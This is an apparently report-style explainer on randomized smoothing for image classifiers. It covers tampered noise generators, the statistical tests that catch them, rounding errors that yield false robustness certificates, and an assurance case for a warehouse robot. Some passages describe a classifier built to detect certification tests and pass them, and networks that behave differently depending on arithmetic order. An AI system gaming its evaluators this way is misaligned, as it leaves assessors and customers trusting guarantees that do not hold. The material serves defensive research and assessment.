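The experiment used 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, not satellite images. Dahiya and colleagues certified each one using 10,000 noisy copies and an α of 0.001. They compared the true and tampered radii only for photographs that got the same class both times.

They first replaced the Gaussian noise entirely. Uniform noise more than doubled the radius for 28% of the compared photographs, but only 128 of the 374 previously correct answers stayed correct, a drop that anyone monitoring accuracy would notice.

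The changes to individual bits were harder to spot:

| Change to the noise | Radius more than 1.5 times too large | Radius more than doubled | Largest increase | Correct answers kept, out of 374 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every negative value made positive | 28% | 18% | 81 times | 287 |
| Every second negative value | 22% | 13% | 36 times | 341 |
| Every third negative value | 14% | 8% | 27 times | 354 |
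| Every fifth negative value | 9% | 5% | 18 times | 363 |
| Every value pulled towards zero | 26% | 16% | 41 times | 349 |
| Every second value | 14% | 8% | 16 times | 346 |
| Every third value | 10% | 6% | 10 times | 362 |
| Every fifth value | 7% | 4% | 6 times | 369 |

Reshaping the other 55 bits had much less effect. At its strongest setting, this attack increased the radius by more than half for only 4% of photographs and reduced it for 58%. Dahiya and colleagues put all reductions in one category, so their results don't show how far a radius fell. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an attacker could make the analyst trust a false tank than that an attacker could hide a real one.

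The 81-fold increase is less serious than it sounds. No radius could exceed 0.80, so the one that grew 81-fold must have started below 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels in a single colour value. An image with a radius that small is almost on the decision boundary. An attacker still gains something, because the analyst would have seen from the true radius that the vote was nearly even.

The strongest bit-level change reduced the number of correct answers from 374 to 314 out of 500. A defender who only watches accuracy would probably notice that drop, though Dahiya and colleagues think such a defender would miss all the bit-level changes. Pulling every value towards zero is harder to notice because it left 370 answers correct, including some that had been wrong or missing before. It more than doubled the radius almost as often as the strongest bit-level change did.

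How much harm an inflated radius does depends on whether adversarial inputs lie within it. Dahiya and colleagues measured accuracy and radius but did not search for such inputs. They quote figures from Cohen and colleagues, who attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier. That attack found an adversarial input 17% of the time when it could change an image by up to 1.5 times its certified radius, and 53% of the time when the limit was twice the radius. These figures are only a rough guide to what an attacker would find in CIFAR-10 photographs or satellite images.

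### Which tests detect the tampering

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-22, a suite of 15 statistical tests for random bits. The simplest, the frequency test, counts how many bits are ones. Dahiya and colleagues ran the suite on 1,000 streams of a million bits from each generator. Under NIST's recommendations, a good generator should pass each test on at least 980 of 1,000 streams. The untampered PCG64 passed the suite.

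On streams of this length, several tests detected the tampering. When every fifth negative value was made positive, only 299 streams passed the frequency test, 322 passed the cumulative sums test and 805 passed the runs test. When every fifth value was pulled towards zero, the figures were 309, 323 and 233. NIST's tests failed to detect the attack only on shorter streams, although the paper's abstract claims that they fail to detect it. For these two versions, which were the subtlest, the pass rates dropped clearly only above 100,000 bits, whereas NIST's minimum length for the three tests is 100 bits.

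The tampering is easier to detect in longer streams. Flipping every fifth negative value turns a tenth of all sign bits from 1 to 0, so the share of ones in the whole stream falls from 50% to 49.84%. The sampling error of that share is 0.5/√n for n bits. With 10,000 bits, the error is 0.5 percentage points, much larger than the 0.16-point drop caused by the tampering. With a million bits, it is 0.05 points, about a third of the drop. On this calculation, 29% of the million-bit streams should pass the frequency test, close to the 299 in 1,000 that did.

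Another result in the same experiment looks wrong. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, failed the frequency test on all 1,000 streams. A bias that large would be startling in such a widely used generator, so a mistake in preparing its data seems more likely.

A million bits provide enough noise for only about five copies of one CIFAR-10 photograph, and each certificate uses 10,000 copies. An analyst therefore has plenty of data for long tests and no good reason to limit them to 100 bits.

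Testing the finished noise takes less data than testing the random bits used to generate it. When every fifth negative value is flipped to positive, the average noise value is 0.16σ instead of zero. The average of 1,000 values has a sampling error of 0.03σ, so this shift is about five times the error. Those 1,000 values come from 64,000 bits, which are too few for the frequency test to detect the tampering reliably.

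Dahiya and colleagues also used the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely a set of numbers follows a bell curve. On 5,000 values, it detected seven of the eight changes in the table. It missed the generator that pulled every fifth value towards zero. That generator's p-value was 0.045, meaning that properly Gaussian noise would look at least this irregular 4.5% of the time. This was above NIST's threshold of 0.01, so the generator passed. But when the researchers ran the test 1,000 times and required 980 passes, the generator failed with only 100 values per run.

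They tried six such tests in all. The amount of noise a test needed depended on the type of tampering, and every tampered generator conclusively failed all six only when the sample reached 100,000 values. At that size, one of the six also rejected the untampered PCG64. Dahiya and colleagues recommend using several tests together, with samples of around 100,000 values.

Even this would not stop an attacker who knew which tests the analyst ran. They could shape the noise to pass those tests, or tamper with it only while the system processed images of one region.

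### Whether an attacker could reach the generator

Dahiya and colleagues argue that such access is realistic, citing Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised in the 2000s. They say the US National Security Agency (NSA) pushed for its inclusion. Researchers had raised concerns by 2005, but the security company RSA still made Dual EC the default generator in its encryption library. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme for covertly weakening encryption standards.

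That September, NIST reopened its generator standards for public comment. NIST (2014) says it immediately recommended against using Dual EC, and the following April it removed the algorithm from its draft guidance and kept the other three.

Dual EC is good evidence that a capable attacker can get a suspect generator into trusted products and keep it there for years. But its supposed backdoor served a different purpose, letting someone who knew a secret predict the random numbers behind encryption keys. Dahiya and colleagues cite no real case of anyone reshaping a classifier's noise.

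A predictable generator would also be dangerous for the tank classifier, even if its noise were perfectly Gaussian. The smoothing certificate does not hold if the attacker knows the noise in advance, and no test of the noise's distribution would reveal the problem.

The analyst also relies on many suppliers for random numbers, including the makers of the software library, the compiler and the processor, and perhaps a cloud company. Dahiya and colleagues also describe hardware attacks that flip bits in memory or on their way to the graphics card. Generating the noise on a local computer does not solve the problem if the classifier runs on someone else's server, because the server's operator could remove the noise with a diffusion model and add their own.

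Someone who runs that server could more simply change the classifier's answers directly. Tampering with the noise makes more sense if the analyst checks the model and its answers but not the random numbers, or if the attacker supplies only the random number generator. Few attackers are in that position, but an intelligence service that has corrupted one widely used component could be.

### Choosing a generator

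The analyst's organisation should know where its random numbers come from. It can record the supplier and version of every component that produces or shapes the noise, build those components from source code that its own staff have reviewed, and check before each run that nobody has changed the files.

SP 800-22 itself states that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010), so a supplier cannot use an SP 800-22 result as proof of quality. NIST (2016) calls the test software "an experimental system" and gives no guarantees about it. NIST (2022) decided to revise the document, partly to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. The 2010 edition is still current but marked for revision, and NIST's *News & Updates* lists no draft of a new edition between late June and 22 October 2026.

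NIST's SP 800-90 series provides better evidence because it covers a generator's design as well as its output. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation*, explain what each of its three parts does:

- SP 800-90A specifies algorithms that expand a seed into a stream of bits. The current edition dates from 2015. NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025) announced a revision that will add a new type of generator, and according to ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs) (N21b)* (2026), a conference listing, NIST was still working on it in April 2026.
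- SP 800-90B covers entropy sources, which provide the unpredictability for the seed. The 2018 edition is current, and NIST (2025) keeps a list of its known misprints.
- SP 800-90C describes how to combine the two. NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025) announced the final version in September 2025, which completed the series.

NIST intends the series for non-cryptographic uses too, so the analyst's organisation could require a generator that follows it. But the series covers only random bits, and a generator that meets all three documents can still feed its bits to a ziggurat program that someone has altered. Dahiya and colleagues therefore want system evaluations to treat the program that shapes the noise as security-critical.

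The series also restricts outsourced randomness. SafeLogic's *Introduction to the SP 800-90 Series Requirements on Random Number Generation*, a vendor's guide to the 2024 draft of SP 800-90C, explains that the draft approved no generator that fetches entropy on demand from outside the device. A device could take an outside seed only once. The four designs NIST lists for the final version are consistent with these limits, so a cloud service that sent the analyst fresh entropy for every image would probably not qualify.

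### Checks at start-up and during use

Because a pseudorandom generator is deterministic, a sound copy must produce the same output from the same seed. Barker and colleagues describe how accredited laboratories already use this property to validate SP 800-90A generators. The laboratory gives the developer a set of inputs, and the developer returns the generator's responses for checking.

The analyst's organisation could do the same with finished noise. Its software would log the seed for each certificate, and staff would regenerate a random selection of the noise on a second computer with independently sourced software. The two sets should match apart from tiny rounding differences, and any larger mismatch would expose the tampering, whatever distribution the attacker had chosen. If an attacker tampered with 1% of certificates, checking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at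 least one of them. The software must be independently sourced because a second copy of a corrupted library would reproduce the corrupted noise.

This comparison does not show that the seed was unpredictable. NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (SP 800-90B) requires developers to protect the noise source from an attacker's knowledge or influence as far as possible. It also requires a restart test, in which the developer restarts the source 1,000 times and collects 1,000 outputs each time, because a source can look unpredictable over one long run and still produce similar sequences after every restart. The test would be particularly relevant if the analyst's computer started each day from the same saved state.

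Dahiya and colleagues consider continuous testing impractical for machine learning because the full NIST suite takes hours. Cryptographers who distrust a supplied generator usually pass its output through one of their own, but this takes several thousand instructions per value. A certificate for one CIFAR-10 photograph uses about 31 million noise values. At 3,000 instructions per value, a processor core that executes three billion instructions a second would need about half a minute to process them. A 224-by-224-pixel section of a satellite image would take about 25 minutes. An analyst might accept that delay for one important target, but not for thousands of images.

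Simpler checks can be faster. Computing the average, spread, symmetry and tails of the noise takes a few operations per value, far fewer than running the classifier on the noisy copies. The software could run these checks at start-up and again for every certificate. It should measure the noise just before the noisy copies enter the classifier, because saving them as whole brightness levels would change the noise distribution.

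At a threshold of 0.01, properly random noise fails one check in 100, so an analyst who certifies 200 images a day would get about two false alarms a day from each test. The software could repeat a failed check on fresh noise and withhold the certificate if that failed too. Someone would then have to examine the uncertified image, because if the system recorded "no tank" instead, an attacker could hide a tank by tampering with the noise obviously enough to fail both checks.

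## A certification test deceived by rounding errors

A computer can distort the noise even if nobody has tampered with the generator, because it rounds the sum whenever it adds noise to a pixel. The proof behind a smoothing certificate is about real numbers, which can have unlimited digits, but the program that issues it usually stores each number in 16, 32 or 64 bits.

Dahiya and colleagues point out that in security engineering, "certification" also means a proof that software does exactly what its specification says. A smoothing certificate includes no such proof. It assumes that the program does what the theorem describes, which somebody has to check separately.

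In a hypothetical case, an assessor decides whether image classifiers may go on sale. A developer submits a classifier, and the assessor tests it on 1,000 images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The classifier passes if it classifies enough images correctly with a large enough certified radius. If rounding errors make the radii too large, an unsafe classifier can pass.

### How rounding gives away the original

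Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. Large numbers are therefore spaced further apart than small ones, and adding a small number to a large one loses the small number's last digits.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) illustrates this with a toy 8-bit format. Its numbers are 0.125 apart between 2 and 4, and 0.25 apart between 4 and 8. To get from 6.5 to 2.125, the computer would have to add −4.375, which the format cannot store. The closest numbers it can store, −4.5 and −4.25, give 2 and 2.25. Anyone who sees 2.125 therefore knows that it is not a noisy copy of 6.5.

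Smoothing relies on the noise to hide such clues. Two similar images should produce nearly the same range of noisy copies, so the vote on one also gives information about the other. If the last digits show which image a copy came from, a base classifier can treat the two images differently, however similar they look.

Voráček and Hein built a classifier that does this for a single brightness value x between 0 and 1. It returns class 1 if

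(x ⊖ a) ⊕ a = x,

and class 0 otherwise. Here a is 210/255, and the circled signs stand for subtraction and addition with the computer's rounding. With real numbers the equation always holds, so the classifier would always return 1. On a computer it holds for nearly every x that results from adding noise to a, but it often fails for other values.

They set σ to 0.5 and α to 0.001, and drew 100,000 noisy copies of a. The classifier put essentially all in class 1. By a cautious statistical bound, the true share was at least 0.994, which gives a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.994), or 1.26. Since brightness only runs from 0 to 1, this certificate guarantees class 1 for every possible brightness. But at x = 0, which is 0.82 from a, the classifier put only 46% of noisy copies in class 1, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0.

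Drawing more copies or choosing a smaller α would not fix this, because the estimate at a is accurate and the error comes from applying it to other inputs. The tighter bound that most researchers use gives an even larger false radius, 1.9.

### From one brightness value to a test set

The effect is much stronger in a whole image. With σ at 1, Voráček and Hein found that every brightness value of at least 5/255 has another value, at most two levels away, that could not have produced at least 1% of the first value's noisy copies. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values. If half of them are bright enough and each is changed in this way, the chance that the altered image could also have produced a given noisy copy of the original is at most 0.99^1,536, or about one in five million. Among 100,000 copies, the chance that even one could have come from both images is at most about 2%. The vote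 on the original therefore gives almost no information about the altered image.

They used the rounding errors to build a classifier that memorised 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes. If the last digits of a noisy copy match a memorised image, the classifier returns that image's class. Otherwise it decides from a single colour value. With σ at 1 and α at 0.001, smoothing certified the right class for all 1,000 images at a radius of 3. Yet each image had an adversarial input within a distance of 1, made by changing one colour value by 240 brightness levels and every other value by one level.

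Voráček and Hein warn that a dishonest developer could use this to pass a certification test. In the diesel emissions scandal, carmakers built cars that detected laboratory tests and polluted less during them. A developer who knew the assessor's test images could similarly combine the memorising classifier with an ordinary network. The product would use the memorised answer when the memorising classifier's vote is nearly unanimous, as it is on the test images, and the ordinary network when the vote is split about evenly, as it is on unfamiliar images.

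Customers would then get an ordinary network with certificates that don't apply to it. Voráček and Hein describe this as a possibility and cite no real case, but they expect the EU's AI Act to lead regulators to test certified robustness. An assessor would probably question a score of 100%, because none of the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the paper's tests certified more than 17% of images even at a radius of 2. A careful cheat could aim for a more believable score by memorising only some of the test images.

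For ordinary classifiers, Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between standard certificates and ones protected against rounding errors. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the share certified at each radius differed by at most one percentage point, and sampling could easily cause such a difference. An honest developer's published results are therefore probably about right. They add that failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists, and an assessor can't assume that every developer is honest.

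### A repair for digital images

Digital images store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The repair rounds every noisy copy to whole numbers too, so the copy has no extra digits that could identify the original. In the proof, this rounding is part of the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier, so the radius formula stays the same.

It is not quite enough to add Gaussian noise in the usual way and then round. Voráček and Hein estimate that if the program rounded to about two decimal places, 14% of ImageNet-sized copies would contain a value so close to a rounding boundary that an earlier error could push it across. The program that generates the Gaussian noise also makes rounding errors. The repair therefore draws whole-number noise directly:

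1. For each whole number j, it calculates the probability that Gaussian noise would round to j. With σ measured in brightness levels, this is Φ((j + ½)/σ) − Φ((j − ½)/σ).
2. It uses very precise arithmetic to turn these probabilities into cut-off points on a scale from 0 to 2⁶⁴.
3. For each colour value, it draws a random 64-bit whole number and finds which two cut-off points it falls between. This determines j.
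4. It adds j to the original brightness and limits the result to a fixed range. Adding whole numbers of this size causes no rounding error.

If a draw lands exactly on a cut-off point, the program counts that copy as a vote against the class it is certifying. For 100,000 ImageNet-sized copies, the chance that this happens even once is below four in a million.

The repair assumes only that the computer has a source of independent bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1. A tampered generator breaks this assumption. An ordinary pseudorandom generator doesn't strictly meet it either, so Voráček and Hein suggest a cryptographically secure one, whose output no practical test can distinguish from true randomness.

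The repair reduced the certified radius in the one-dimensional example from 1.26 to 0.6, below the distance of 0.82 at which the answer changes. The memorising classifier's certified radii also no longer covered the adversarial inputs.

The cost depends on whether the assessor uses the same noise for every image:

| Images | Standard method | Repair, same noise for all images | Repair, new noise for each image |
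|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 seconds | 9.87 seconds | 31.70 seconds |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 seconds | 8.67 seconds | 129 seconds |

Calculating the cut-off points takes another four to six minutes, but only once. With shared noise, each certificate still has at most the stated chance of being invalid, but one unlucky draw can invalidate many certificates at once. A developer who knew the noise in advance could train a classifier to do well on it, so the assessor should draw the noise after receiving the classifier.

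### Certificates without sampling can fail too

Jin and colleagues also attacked certificates that use no random samples. The simplest are for linear classifiers, which assign a class according to whether w·x + b is positive or negative, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The exact distance from x to the decision boundary is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. With exact arithmetic, no change smaller than R can alter the class. Jin and colleagues moved each input by the computed R straight towards the boundary, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values.

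They counted successes in two ways. The looser count uses the size of the attacker's change as computed by ordinary software, which may round it down. The stricter count uses a guaranteed upper limit on the true size.

| Target | Success, ordinary distance | Success, guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers of handwritten digits, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
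| Small neural network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Ordinary neural network, mixed-integer verifier | 15.83% | Not tested |
| Artificial neural network, mixed-integer verifier | 60.76% | Not tested |

The verifiers in the table are programs that try to prove that no change of a given size can alter a network's answer. Here they certified distances at which Jin and colleagues had already found an adversarial input. The artificial network had only positive weights in its hidden layer, which made it easier to attack.

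These percentages show how often a guarantee failed, but not by how much. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the adversarial change measured 333.6087764918924. An attacker who can make a change that large can almost certainly make one slightly larger, so the violation hardly affects safety. But with inputs of 3.3 billion and very small weights, the rounding error in the radius grew to about 1,000, so subtracting a small fixed margin from every radius is not a reliable fix.

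Jin and colleagues also reported success rates of up to 21.11% against randomised smoothing. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and suspect that luck played a part. The attack tried up to 1,000 variations of each image and accepted a simple majority vote as proof that the answer had changed, so an unlucky sample could count as a success. The results support this explanation, because at the highest noise level the success rate fell from 21.11% with 100 noisy copies to 4.79% with 10,000, and adding copies does not reduce rounding errors.

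Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. Since a computer cannot store 1/3 exactly, it stores the nearest numbers it can represent below and above it. At every later step, it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true result stays between them. The program then reports the lower limit of R as the certified radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to 0% on both counts, but Jin and colleagues did not test it on neural networks.

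Applying interval arithmetic only to the radius formula would not repair smoothing, because rounding has already altered the noisy copies before the program calculates the radius. The computer that runs the classifier may also add numbers in a different order from the verifier, which can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In 64-bit arithmetic, working from left to right can give 0, because rounding removes the 1 in the first step, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums and calculate the parts in parallel, and the order of addition can change from run to run.

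Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested approved networks that could misbehave on another computer. A developer could hide a fault this way without knowing any of the assessor's test images.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this problem. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines a certifier that uses exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. The certifier still issued false certificates, because the network it certified ran in floating-point arithmetic. Rounding errors were too small to matter for the practical models in that paper, but the certifier did not check this.

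### Other mismatches between proof and program

Some programs violate the assumptions of the smoothing proof without any rounding error. The proof requires the base classifier to treat each noisy copy independently of earlier ones. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on. With 100,000 copies per image, the first ten images would get a large certified radius for class 0 and all later images would get one for class 1, regardless of what the images showed.

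A less obvious version could count similar inputs. An ordinary user rarely submits 100,000 noisy copies of one photograph, so the program could treat a high count as a sign that someone was certifying it. Software can also gain memory by accident, for example by adjusting each image using the average of all the images it processes at the same time.

Choosing the noise strength σ separately for each image causes another mismatch. Developers want weak noise for images near a decision boundary, where strong noise would cause mistakes, and strong noise elsewhere, to get a larger radius. But the standard proof assumes that the original and altered images get the same σ, and an attacker's change to the image can also change σ.

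Even a small difference in noise level matters in a large image. Noise moves a copy of an image with d values by a distance close to σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ at 0.5, that is about 27.7, and nearly all copies fall within about 1 of it. If the noise is 5% weaker, the typical distance is 26.3, so a worst-case classifier could distinguish the two noise levels and return a different class for each. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* calculates that when 99.9% of copies get the same class, the proof holds only if the altered image's σ is at most 4.7% lower on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% lower on ImageNet. The paper concludes that earlier methods with input-dependent noise lacked formal guarantees.

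Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found a way around this limit. They prove that σ may vary between images as long as it is constant within the certified radius of each one. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list and certifies that choice out to a radius R_σ. The main classifier then certifies the class out to a radius R_c. The final guarantee covers

R = min(R_σ, R_c),

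and its failure probability is at most the sum of the two separate failure probabilities. If the choice of σ is certified to 0.4 and the class to 0.9, the guarantee ends at 0.4. The method takes about 60% more computing than ordinary smoothing. Some earlier methods kept σ constant by storing a region around each image they had processed, which made later answers depend on earlier test images.

In other recent work, the theorem applies to a different classifier from the one that would run in use. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give each pixel its own noise level. The standard proof can accommodate this if the levels are the same for every image, but in one version of the method a network chooses them for each image. Hong and colleagues recognise the problem and prove their guarantee for noise levels fixed by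 the original image. However, their prediction procedure calculates the levels from the image it receives, which during an attack is the altered one, and it has no access to the original.

Discarding some of the noisy copies can also invalidate a certificate. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a system that discards nine out of ten copies, for instance because the classifier is unsure about them. If nine out of ten of the remaining copies get the same class, the program may put 0.9 into the radius formula and report a radius of 1.28σ. But only 9% of all the copies were both kept and assigned to that class. If another class got the remaining 1%, a valid radius is

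(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) = 0.49σ.

Khilji and colleagues examined AuditVotes, a released program with a filter of this kind, and confirmed that the answer changed within radii calculated from only the votes the filter kept. Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes this and needs no extra runs of the classifier.

### What an independent assessor should demand

The assessor should use test images that the developer has never seen, because memorisation doesn't help a classifier on unfamiliar images. Certifying a public set as well would allow a comparison. If a classifier gets a certified radius of 0.5 on 85% of the public images but on only 55% of 1,000 hidden ones, sampling error cannot explain the difference. The assessor has to replace the hidden images after a few tests, since developers can learn about them from repeated results.

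Keeping the test images secret doesn't prevent every trick, because some work without knowledge of the test set. Voráček and Hein's brightness check works on any image that has a brightness of 210/255 at a chosen position. The behaviour of Szász and colleagues' networks depends on the computer running them, whatever image they receive. The assessor therefore needs the source code and the trained weights, and should confirm that the product on sale uses the same code and weights.

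With the code, the assessor can check each assumption of the proof against the program:

- The program keeps nothing from one noisy copy to the next. Running the same copies in a different order, in smaller groups and after a restart should give the same votes, apart from tiny rounding differences.
- The noise level is fixed, or the program certifies that it stays constant within the radius.
- Every copy that the program discards counts towards the total.
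- The classifier sees only whole-number brightness values, drawn as in Voráček and Hein's repair.

The tests should use the same precision, processor, software libraries and batch sizes as the product. Voráček and Hein's false certificates probably disappear if some calculations use 32 bits and others 64, so an assessor who works in 64 bits could miss a fault that appears on a device using 32 or 16. If the product runs on several kinds of processor, each needs its own test. A developer could make testing easier by using fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues suggest because its rounding error can be firmly limited.

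Finally, somebody other than the developer should write a second certification program from the published proof and compare its radii with the developer's. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an error that such a comparison can reveal. An earlier certifier estimated how strongly a network reacts to changes in its input. For a network with only two weights, both tiny, rounding reduced that estimate to zero, so the certifier approved every output against changes of any size. A new certifier using exact fractions calculated a small positive value and did not certify an output on the decision boundary.

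As with the satellite analyst's check, the second program needs noise software from an independent source. The assessor can also run both programs on simple classifiers for which the correct answer is known. Voráček and Hein's one-dimensional example takes only a few lines of code, and any program that certifies a radius above 0.82 for it has failed.

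## Building the assurance case for a randomised defence

Checking a smoothing program shows whether its certificates are valid, but people who work beside a robot need to know whether it will stop for them. The robot's maker can argue that it will in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The invented warehouse truck is such a robot. It drives at up to 1.5 metres a second, and its camera system can recognise a person from 6 metres away. The truck needs 1 metre to stop, which leaves 5 metres, enough for about 33 decisions at top speed and ten decisions a second. It brakes after two "blocked" answers in a row. A laser scanner at ankle height also stops the truck when anything crosses its beam, but the camera is there to detect people who lean into the aisle from a rack or a raised platform, because the scanner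 can't.

Suppose the robot meets 20 people an hour and the scanner misses one in 2,000 of them, which is 0.01 people an hour. Performance level d in ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related controls of machinery, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The system meets that limit only if the camera misses fewer than one in 10,000 of the people the scanner misses.

The attacker is anyone who can enter the warehouse. They can wear one printed sticker at a time, up to 12.5 centimetres wide, or put it up and leave it there for weeks. They may have bought an identical robot and tested stickers on it at home. They can't touch the camera, the computer or the source of random numbers in the warehouse's own robots.

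The top claim is that the robot hits a person less than once in a million hours in this warehouse, even when such an attacker is present.

### Whether to randomise at all

Before arguing that smoothing is safe, the maker should check whether a simpler design works better. In a fair comparison, every design has the same training images, camera and 100 milliseconds per decision. The maker also sets each design's threshold so that all of them stop unnecessarily at the same rate, say once per shift. Otherwise a design that brakes for shadows would look safest. Attackers get equal time and knowledge for each design, but they must tailor the attack to it, as the adaptive tests of random resizing and DiffPure showed.

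| Design | Model runs per decision | What the maker can prove about attacks | Same image submitted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | Nothing | Same answer |
| Adversarial training | 1 | Nothing in general | Same answer |
| Smoothing with fixed noise | 100 | Nothing, if the attacker knows the noise | Same answer |
| Smoothing with fresh noise | 100 | With far more runs, stability under small changes | Answer can differ |
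| Derandomised smoothing | 96 in the example below | Stability under any sticker up to a stated width | Same answer |

The comparison should include a stronger version of adversarial training than is usual. An adversarially trained network runs only once per decision, so with the same computation as smoothing, the maker can use a larger network or a higher-resolution image. The comparison should also include smoothing with fixed noise, which Lucas and colleagues found about as robust as smoothing with fresh noise when the decision was a vote over five or more noisy copies of the input.

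The certificate from fresh noise is little help here, because a sticker lies far outside it, as it did on the stop sign.

### What derandomised smoothing proves

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) replaces random noise with a complete set of partial views. The base classifier receives one vertical band of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out, and votes on each band. An image has only as many bands as columns, so the defence can evaluate them all. The result therefore involves no sampling and no α.

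The proof is a matter of counting. If a band is s pixels wide and the attacker's patch is m pixels wide, the patch touches at most

m + s − 1

bands, and all the others look exactly as they did before. Each band it touches can take one vote from the leading class and give one to a rival. The leader therefore still wins if its lead is greater than 2(m + s − 1), whatever the attacker prints on the patch.

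On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's classifier labelled 83.8% of unattacked images correctly. For 57.6% of images, they proved that the classifier's answer was correct and that no patch of 5 by 5 pixels could change it.

A plain majority doesn't suit our robot, because most bands show an empty aisle even when somebody is in it. The maker can instead have the robot stop when the classifier finds a person in at least 25 bands. Suppose the image has 96 columns and each band is 12 pixels wide. At 2.5 metres, a person half a metre wide takes up 40 columns and so appears in 51 bands. The classifier recognises the person in 48 of them. A 12.5-centimetre sticker takes up 10 columns and touches at most 21 bands, so the classifier still finds the person in at least 27 and the robot stops. In an empty aisle where the classifier wrongly flags two bands, the sticker can add at most 21, for a total of 23,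 which is too low to stop the robot.

With these figures, the robot is guaranteed to stop only once the person is within about 2.7 metres. That leaves enough room to brake, but at 6 metres the sticker can still hide the person. Closer than about 2.1 metres, the sticker is wide enough in the image to cause a false stop. Two separate stickers can affect 42 bands, which removes the guarantee at 2.5 metres as well. If only a person's arm and head are visible, they may be no wider than the sticker, which can then cover them completely and leave no band that reveals the person.

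Other forms of derandomised smoothing cover other changes. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) limits the sum of all the changes to the pixel values. Its random numbers can all come from a single shared offset, and a digital image has few enough useful offsets for the program to try each one. If λ sets the strength of the noise, with brightness running from 0 to 1, the certified total is

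λ × (p_A − p_B),

which can't exceed λ. A sticker of 10 by 10 pixels that changes 300 colour values by half the brightness range makes a total change of 150. Covering it would take noise far too strong for the classifier to recognise anything.

Smoothing uses Gaussian noise against Euclidean changes, and this noise has too many possible patterns to list. Deterministic methods for those changes usually restrict the network itself, as LipNeXt does.

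The bands fit this attacker better than Gaussian noise does, so the maker needs a good reason to choose the noise. Suppose tests show that the bands miss too many people who lean out of racks, because so little of each person is visible. Suppose they also show that smoothing with fresh noise misses fewer attacked people than adversarial training or fixed noise does, at the same rate of false stops. The maker therefore chooses fresh noise with 100 copies per decision, and has to defend that choice in the assurance case.

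### The claims and what would defeat them

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York published an established method for such arguments, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, known as AMLAS. It has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument and the evidence for it:

1. Scoping describes the system, its surroundings and the hazards to which the learned component can contribute. For the robot, this includes the scanner's blind spot.
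2. Safety requirements turn the system's limit into something engineers can measure in the model, such as one missed person in 10,000.
3. Data management shows that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements. The robot's images need many people leaning from racks, although such people are rare.
4. Model learning records how the developers built the model and why they chose that design. The comparison of defences belongs here.
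5. Verification tests the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Deployment shows that the model still meets its requirements inside the robot, with its real camera, computer and fallback.

AMLAS is a general method, so the maker has to add the claims about chance and attackers. Writing down a defeater for each claim helps. A defeater is a reason the claim could be false even if the evidence is genuine.

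| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner misses at most one person in 2,000 | Site survey and recorded encounters | A new platform that puts more people above the beam |
| Without an attack, the camera misses at most one in 10,000 of those people | About 30,000 independent encounters without a miss | Test subjects who don't resemble the staff |
| One sticker up to 12.5 cm wide does not hide a person | Failure of a well-equipped attacking team to find one that does | A better attack |
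| Fresh noise protects people better than the alternatives | Comparison on equal terms | A weak attack on the chosen design |
| The program adds the noise and counts the votes as specified | Replays on independent software, with noise and rounding checks | Test seeds left in the product |
| Decisions arrive within 100 milliseconds | Timing on a hot, busy computer | An update that slows the computer |
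| Abstentions lead to a safe state | Forced abstentions at every speed | Staff who override the robot |
| The evidence still applies to the robots in use | Change records and monitoring | A change that nobody reported |

The claim about stickers is the only one to which the maker can't attach a failure rate, but the effect of its failure on the top claim is easy to calculate. If a sticker hid everybody from the camera, only the scanner could detect them, and the robot would fail to detect somebody 0.01 times an hour, which is 10,000 times the limit.

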